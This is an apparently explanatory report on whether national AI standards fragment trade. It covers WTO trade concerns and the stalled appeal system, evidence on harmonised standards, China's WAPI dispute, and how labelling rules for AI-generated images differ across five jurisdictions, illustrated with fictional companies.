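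Other concerns involve rules for products that contain software. According to the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), China was the only member to raise a concern about the EU's proposed cybersecurity requirements for digital products. In 2022, Japan objected to a Chinese standard on the security of office equipment, which was still on the Committee's list of previously raised concerns in March 2024 (WTO, 2024). It was a GB/T standard, which is formally only a recommendation, so governments sometimes complain about standards that are not mandatory.

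According to a November 2025 WTO report, members often resolve concerns without litigation. In the Committee's own records, however, Lachmann counts only 25 of 886 concerns marked as fully or partly resolved, and none of those 25 is digital. But members seldom report that they have settled a concern. When another WTO body, the Council for Trade in Goods, asked them to do so in 2025, they described nearly half of the concerns raised there as at least partly resolved.

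Concerns about politically important laws tend to last. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law in the TBT Committee 26 times, often by referring to their earlier statements. Repeating a concern keeps pressure on the government that made the law and shows companies in the complaining countries that their governments are acting, but China can easily give the same answer each time.

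### Rules without a working appeal court

No AI standard appears to have reached a formal WTO dispute. Members have started 57 disputes involving the TBT Agreement, and 11 of these led to rulings on it. Each of the 11 was the subject of a specific trade concern, but Lachmann found that no specific trade concern about digital trade had become a dispute by the end of 2025.

A country that did bring an AI case might not get a binding result, because the loser can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and the United States, which accuses it of exceeding its powers, blocks new appointments. A panel's report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it. While an appeal is pending, they cannot adopt the report, and the complaining country cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

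As a partial solution, the EU, China, Japan and several dozen other members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators, whose decisions bind them. In July 2025 arbitrators under this arrangement decided a case between the EU and China about court orders on patents for telecommunications standards. The EU and China could therefore get a final ruling in a dispute over AI labels. The United States has not joined, so an American complaint against GB 45438-2025 could end in an appeal that nobody hears, as could a Chinese or European complaint against an American rule.

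Without a final ruling, a large economy can retaliate on its own. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to impose trade sanctions on a country that blocks a final ruling. Smaller countries have less leverage. Peru was able to persuade Europe to change its sardine rules because a binding ruling supported it, and it would have had little leverage without one.

The paralysis also leaves legal questions open, including how far the TBT Agreement covers rules on how companies develop AI systems. Panels can still rule on these questions, and governments sometimes accept the rulings, as the EU did in 2024 when it let members adopt the palm oil report without appealing. But Lachmann suggests that some governments avoid disputes because they may want to use similar measures themselves. China, which now has its own compulsory labels and is drafting binding rules for agents, would gain little from a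 ruling that limited how far a government can regulate AI.

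## Do national AI standards divide markets?

Trade law limits how far governments may depart from international standards. AI standards are too new for good estimates of their effect on trade, so the best evidence comes from standards for other products.

### How shared standards affect trade

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, estimated how much trade grows when two countries adopt the same voluntary standard. They matched a database of more than a million standards to trade in about 1,250 product groups among 26 countries between 1995 and 2014. They counted a harmonisation whenever the importing country's standards body issued a document that the exporting country's body had also issued, then compared the change in trade after each harmonisation with the change in trade that no harmonisation affected. Their method allows for growth in each country's market for a product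 and for changes in the general relationship between two countries, such as a new trade agreement.

On average, a harmonisation increased exports of the product group by 0.59%, about as much as a tariff cut of 0.15 percentage points would. But harmonisations are frequent, and Schmidt and Steingress calculate that together they account for 5% to 13% of the growth in trade among these countries. Tariff cuts over the same period contributed much less.

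Standards bodies might harmonise mainly where trade is already growing, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of harmonisation on trade. Schmidt and Steingress found no sign of faster trade growth in the four years before a first harmonisation. They got a similar result, 0.73%, from European standards alone, which national bodies must adopt whether or not local companies want them. However, when they allowed for tariffs on each product, the main estimate fell to 0.36% and became less certain.

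The figure also doesn't directly measure the trade lost to fragmentation, because the data include new shared standards on subjects that had no standard before, as well as shared standards that replaced conflicting national ones. More than 62% of the gain came from trade between European countries and only 1% from trade between emerging economies, so the study is weak evidence about trade between, say, China and India.

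Large companies gain most. In French customs data, only the largest quarter of exporters sold more after a harmonisation, by about 1.1%, and the number of exporters did not change significantly. Schmidt and Steingress explain this by the one-off cost of adapting a product. In an example with invented figures, adapting to a standard costs €300,000, and three companies each sell in two countries:

| Company | Extra profit per country from meeting the standard | Net gain with two different standards | Net gain with one shared standard |
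|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €50,000 | None, as it does not adapt | None, as it does not adapt |
| Medium | €200,000 | None, as it does not adapt | €100,000 |
| Large | €500,000 | €400,000 | €700,000 |

The shared standard is worth €300,000 to the large company, €100,000 to the medium one and nothing to the small one.

Swann's 2010 review for the OECD, *International Standards and Trade*, found that country-specific standards helped trade in some studies and hindered it in others. A national standard can make foreign buyers trust a country's products while also making it more expensive for foreign firms to sell there, and the larger effect varies from case to case.

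ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, is more like ISO/IEC 42001. *International Standards and International Trade* found that the spread of ISO 9000 increased trade between countries because it gave companies a common language and a way to signal quality. Countries with many certificates, mostly European, benefited most, while the cost of compliance made the standard a barrier to trade for countries with few.

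Most of this evidence is about goods. A company that sells AI online has no factory to retool and can add a metadata field at little cost. Safety tests and quality systems are more like the standards in these studies, because a company must pay for them upfront.

### China's wireless security standard

In May 2003 China issued two mandatory standards for wireless local networks, usually sold as Wi-Fi. They required an encryption method called WAPI, which the rest of the world did not use. The Chinese group that developed WAPI said Wi-Fi's own encryption had security flaws. The concern was reasonable, since the IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, approved a stronger security standard, 802.11i, in 2004.

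The way China introduced WAPI caused more alarm than its aim. Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* (2005) that anyone could download the Wi-Fi standard for free, but foreign companies could get access to WAPI only through about two dozen Chinese firms that the government had chosen. These firms, some of them potential competitors, could charge high prices or demand technology in return.

*Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004) recounts the dispute from the viewpoint of the American technology industry, whose trade association Rollins represented. China first planned to enforce the standards from December 2003, then delayed them until June 2004. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to the Chinese government, arguing that the rule would isolate Chinese products from the world market and force foreign suppliers to transfer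 technology. Intel announced that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. On 21 April, after the American vice president raised the matter with Chinese officials, China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. In March 2006 ISO adopted 802.11i and rejected WAPI, which only eight of 25 members supported, according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*. Lawson's *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (2006) reports that opposition had grown partly because the protocol's developers would not disclose its algorithm. The Chinese government said it would continue to support WAPI at home, and 22 Chinese companies formed a group to promote it.

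Cromer argues that China itself could have licensed WAPI to any manufacturer on equal terms. This would have removed the competitors' control over access, but manufacturers would still have had to build different equipment for China, because a wireless device and its router must use the same encryption.

China's labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, avoids most of these problems. Anyone can read it for free, its metadata field needs no licence from a competitor, and the field can be in the same file as other marks. It should therefore divide the market much less than WAPI would have. But if China chooses a more restrictive rule, foreign companies will have less leverage than they had over WAPI. Intel could threaten to withhold chips that Chinese manufacturers needed, whereas Chinese companies now make their own chatbots and image generators.

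### One picture in five jurisdictions

Suppose Lanhe, the fictional image-generator company, has several million users and offers its service in China, the EU, California, India and South Korea. A user in each place generates the same realistic picture of a politician wading through a flood, and a news site publishes it.

| | Visible label | Machine-readable mark | Who must act | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
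| China | "AI" with the Chinese for "generated" or "synthesised", at least 5% of the shortest side | "AIGC" metadata field | Generators, platforms, app stores and users | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | Disclosure of deepfakes, with no fixed wording in the law | Any effective, interoperable, robust and reliable method, as far as feasible | Generators; professional users for deepfakes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for some existing generators |
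| California | Optional for the user, but the generator must offer it | Hidden record of the provider, system, version, time and a unique identifier | Generators with more than a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| India | Prominent label on realistic content | Permanent metadata or a similar method, with a unique identifier, where feasible | Generators and large social networks | 20 February 2026 |
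| South Korea | Clear notice on realistic content | Accepted for other content if the company also notifies the user | Companies that offer generative AI | 22 January 2026 |

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the hidden record must follow widely accepted industry standards and be extremely hard to remove, where feasible. The Act does not name C2PA or any other format. Each day of violation carries a separate $5,000 penalty. SB 1000, a bill awaiting a state Assembly vote as of 10 August 2026, would abolish the optional visible label.

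India's duties are in its Information Technology Rules for online intermediaries, as amended in February 2026. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that minimum. South Korea's duties are in its AI Basic Act, and its government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

Lanhe could probably satisfy all five sets of rules with one file that contains:

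- a bilingual label in a corner, such as "AI生成 / AI-generated", in lettering that meets the Chinese minimum height, with Korean added if necessary;
- the "AIGC" field;
- a signed C2PA record with the system, version, time and unique identifier that California requires;
- a watermark.

The rules therefore do not contradict each other on what this file may contain. They differ more in what happens around it.

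If a user asks for a cartoon dragon, a cautious company would add a visible label in China, because the standard lists image generation among the typical services that need one. The EU and India would not require a visible label, since nobody would mistake the dragon for a real event. Lanhe must either put an unnecessary label on its pictures abroad or produce separate versions.

Chinese law lets a company give users a copy without the visible label if the users accept responsibility for labelling it. In California, the user decides whether to include a visible label. India bars AI generators from letting users remove or suppress the label on realistic content, so Lanhe would have to disable that option there.

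Chinese platforms must look for the "AIGC" field. From January 2027, large platforms in California must look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The C2PA format is likely to qualify, while the "AIGC" field, which only Chinese law requires, may not. A picture with only one of the two marks could lose its label when someone posts it in the other market. Bond and Ren (2025) point out in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* that the EU's Article 50 places no labelling duties on platforms or app stores.

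When a Chinese platform adds entries to the "AIGC" field in a file's metadata, the C2PA check can fail, because the C2PA hash normally covers the file's other metadata too. The platform could prevent this by signing a new C2PA record that includes the original as an ingredient, but Chinese law does not require it to use C2PA.

Bond and Ren expected the differences between China, the EU and other jurisdictions to add significant complexity for companies operating in several of them. For an image file, the extra cost is modest and comes mostly from tracking users' locations and testing several marks together. Lanhe can spread that cost over millions of users, but a two-person start-up may decide to serve only one market.

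### Who numbers the picture?

China, California and India all want AI content to carry a unique identifier, but no international body issues one. IPTC, the news industry body, noted in 2025 that there was no globally recognised way to give individual pieces of content an identification number. It said two of its existing fields, one for pictures and one for videos, could hold such a number.

The Chinese standard lets each company assign its own picture numbers. Two companies could both use "000127", so the number identifies a picture only together with the company's name or code. Software could copy the name and number into an IPTC or C2PA field without losing information.

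IPTC's Digital Source Type field records whether a trained model made a picture. Meta, Apple, Google and Pinterest use it, and C2PA has adopted it, so a mapping between the IPTC and C2PA formats already exists for the most important fact about the file. The value "1" in the Chinese field matches this closely. Other information is harder to translate. The values "2" and "3", for possible and suspected AI content, have no equivalent in IPTC's list, which describes how a picture was made and not how sure a platform is. In the opposite direction, a converter could preserve the basic label but not the whole edit history in a C2PA record, which would not fit into the "AIGC" field.

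### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Voluntary standards can diverge as well. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards, and say companies are unsure which to follow.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard EN 18286 both describe how a company should manage its AI work. Feldmann, the fictional company that sells hiring software, would need policies, trained staff, records and monitoring for either. It could use much of the same paperwork for both, but the two standards serve different ends:

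| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Companies that provide AI systems under the EU's AI Act |
| Starting point | The organisation's activities and objectives | The legal requirements that apply |
| Main concept of risk | Effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm, as in the Act |
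| Legal benefit in the EU | None of its own | Presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management duty |

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of these differences in aim and concept of risk. Europe could have negotiated a joint text with ISO and IEC, but that would have meant persuading countries without such a law to write the AI Act's duties into a global standard.

If Feldmann also sells its software in Canada, a customer there may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Feldmann would pay for a second audit of largely the same system, though an auditor who knows both standards could combine the visits.

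EN 18286 reduces fragmentation inside Europe because CEN and CENELEC rules require national standards bodies to adopt every European standard and withdraw any conflicting national ones. The studies that Schmidt and Steingress review reach different conclusions about how harmonisation affects outsiders. One found that harmonisation between some countries can reduce exports from countries left out. Another found that common European electronics standards increased the number of American companies exporting to the EU, presumably because they had to meet one standard instead of several.

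### What could bring the rules closer?

ISO and CEN have had a cooperation agreement since 1991, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar one. Under each agreement, one body can draft a standard and both can vote on it. The European bodies can also adopt finished international texts, as they did with ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology. International and European bodies can agree more easily on vocabulary than on a quality system that companies will use to show that they comply with a particular law.

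Governments can also coordinate their laws. According to the National Law Review, California moved the start of its Act from January to August 2026 to match the EU's timetable. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes the three academics who chaired the marking and detection group for the EU's labelling code. They say the Californian law helped them define the European rules and the two are aligned. Becker is the law's main sponsor, but the rules support the academics' statement, since under both, companies can choose their method and are expected to use marks that are hard to remove.

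Such open wording makes rules more compatible. A new watermark could satisfy both California's and the EU's rules without any agreement between the two, whereas only the "AIGC" field satisfies the Chinese metadata rule. But open wording also creates uncertainty, as any performance requirement does.

Standards could still diverge within the United States. In May, Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026) listed a pending New York bill that would require generators to attach metadata and social networks to preserve it. It also listed a federal bill that would direct the standards agency NIST to set provenance and watermarking standards.

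Mutual recognition requires less agreement than a common standard. Two countries can accept each other's rules as good enough, or keep their own rules and accept test results from the other country's laboratories. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a testing body outside the EU may assess AI systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. Under such an agreement, a Japanese laboratory could check a Japanese company's biometric system against EU law, so the company would not need to hire a European assessor.

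Mutual recognition of this kind works well when laboratories in both countries run the same test and get similar results. For AI, most of the European standards that would define the tests are unfinished, and test results for generative models are hard to reproduce. Schmidt and Steingress's estimates do not help predict the benefits, because they could not identify mutual recognition in their data.

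Wasi and colleagues argue that incompatible AI rules already act as a trade barrier, especially for small companies, but they do not estimate its size. They propose a common machine-readable format for information on bias, energy use and the origin of data. A company would measure its system once and report the results everywhere, and each country could check them against its own limits. This would save the most work where countries require the same measurements. If one country measures bias by error rates and another by the share of applicants who get interviews, the company must still measure both.

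### China's part in international standards

Twenty years after ISO rejected WAPI, China has a larger role in international standardisation. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports figures from the country's market regulator. Of the 78 standards, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with other countries on an international guideline about the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes.

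The article does not list the standards or explain what "leads" involves, so the count is weak evidence of influence. A country can propose a project and supply its editor, but it cannot pass a standard without other countries' votes. The WAPI vote showed that a large home market does not guarantee other countries' support.

Chinese leadership in setting international standards could reduce fragmentation if China then used those standards at home in place of its own. It could also let Chinese companies shape the standards other countries adopt while China keeps separate mandatory rules for its domestic market. China's labelling rules follow the second pattern so far, since they use a national format, the "AIGC" field.

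### Differences that a shared format cannot remove

Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes rules consistent. Countries can achieve the first without the second. If every government adopted the "AIGC" field, platforms everywhere could read the same label, but governments would still disagree about which pictures need a label, who should be able to trace them and what an AI system may produce.

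The hardest disagreement is over political content. An accurate answer criticising the Chinese government could count as harming the national image under GB/T 45654-2025, China's recommended standard for generative AI services, but be lawful in California. A common format for test reports would let both governments read the results, but it would not make the same answer acceptable to both. The developer would have to run two versions of its model or stay out of one market.

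Similar labels can also serve different purposes. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says in Geopolitechs' account that the Chinese rules are meant to curb false and harmful information and make content easier to trace. California also wants people to know where a picture came from, but it limits what companies may do with personal data. There, a generator's detection tool must report which system made a picture and withhold information about the person who used it. Bond and Ren note that the Chinese field can contain a citizen's identification number if an individual provides the generating service. That field could therefore help a Chinese regulator but create a privacy problem for a tool elsewhere that displays it.

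Agreement on technical matters seems to bring most of the trade gains from shared standards. Health, safety and environmental standards made up 11% of the shared standards that Schmidt and Steingress counted, but only 6% of the resulting growth in trade. Standards for materials, transport and engineering contributed more than 57% of that growth. Schmidt and Steingress also cite theoretical work by Parenti and Vannoorenberghe, in which countries gain from a common standard if their regulators want similar things. By that reasoning, governments have more to gain from negotiating over metadata fields and test reports than over political content, where a common rule would require at least one country to give up a policy it chose deliberately.
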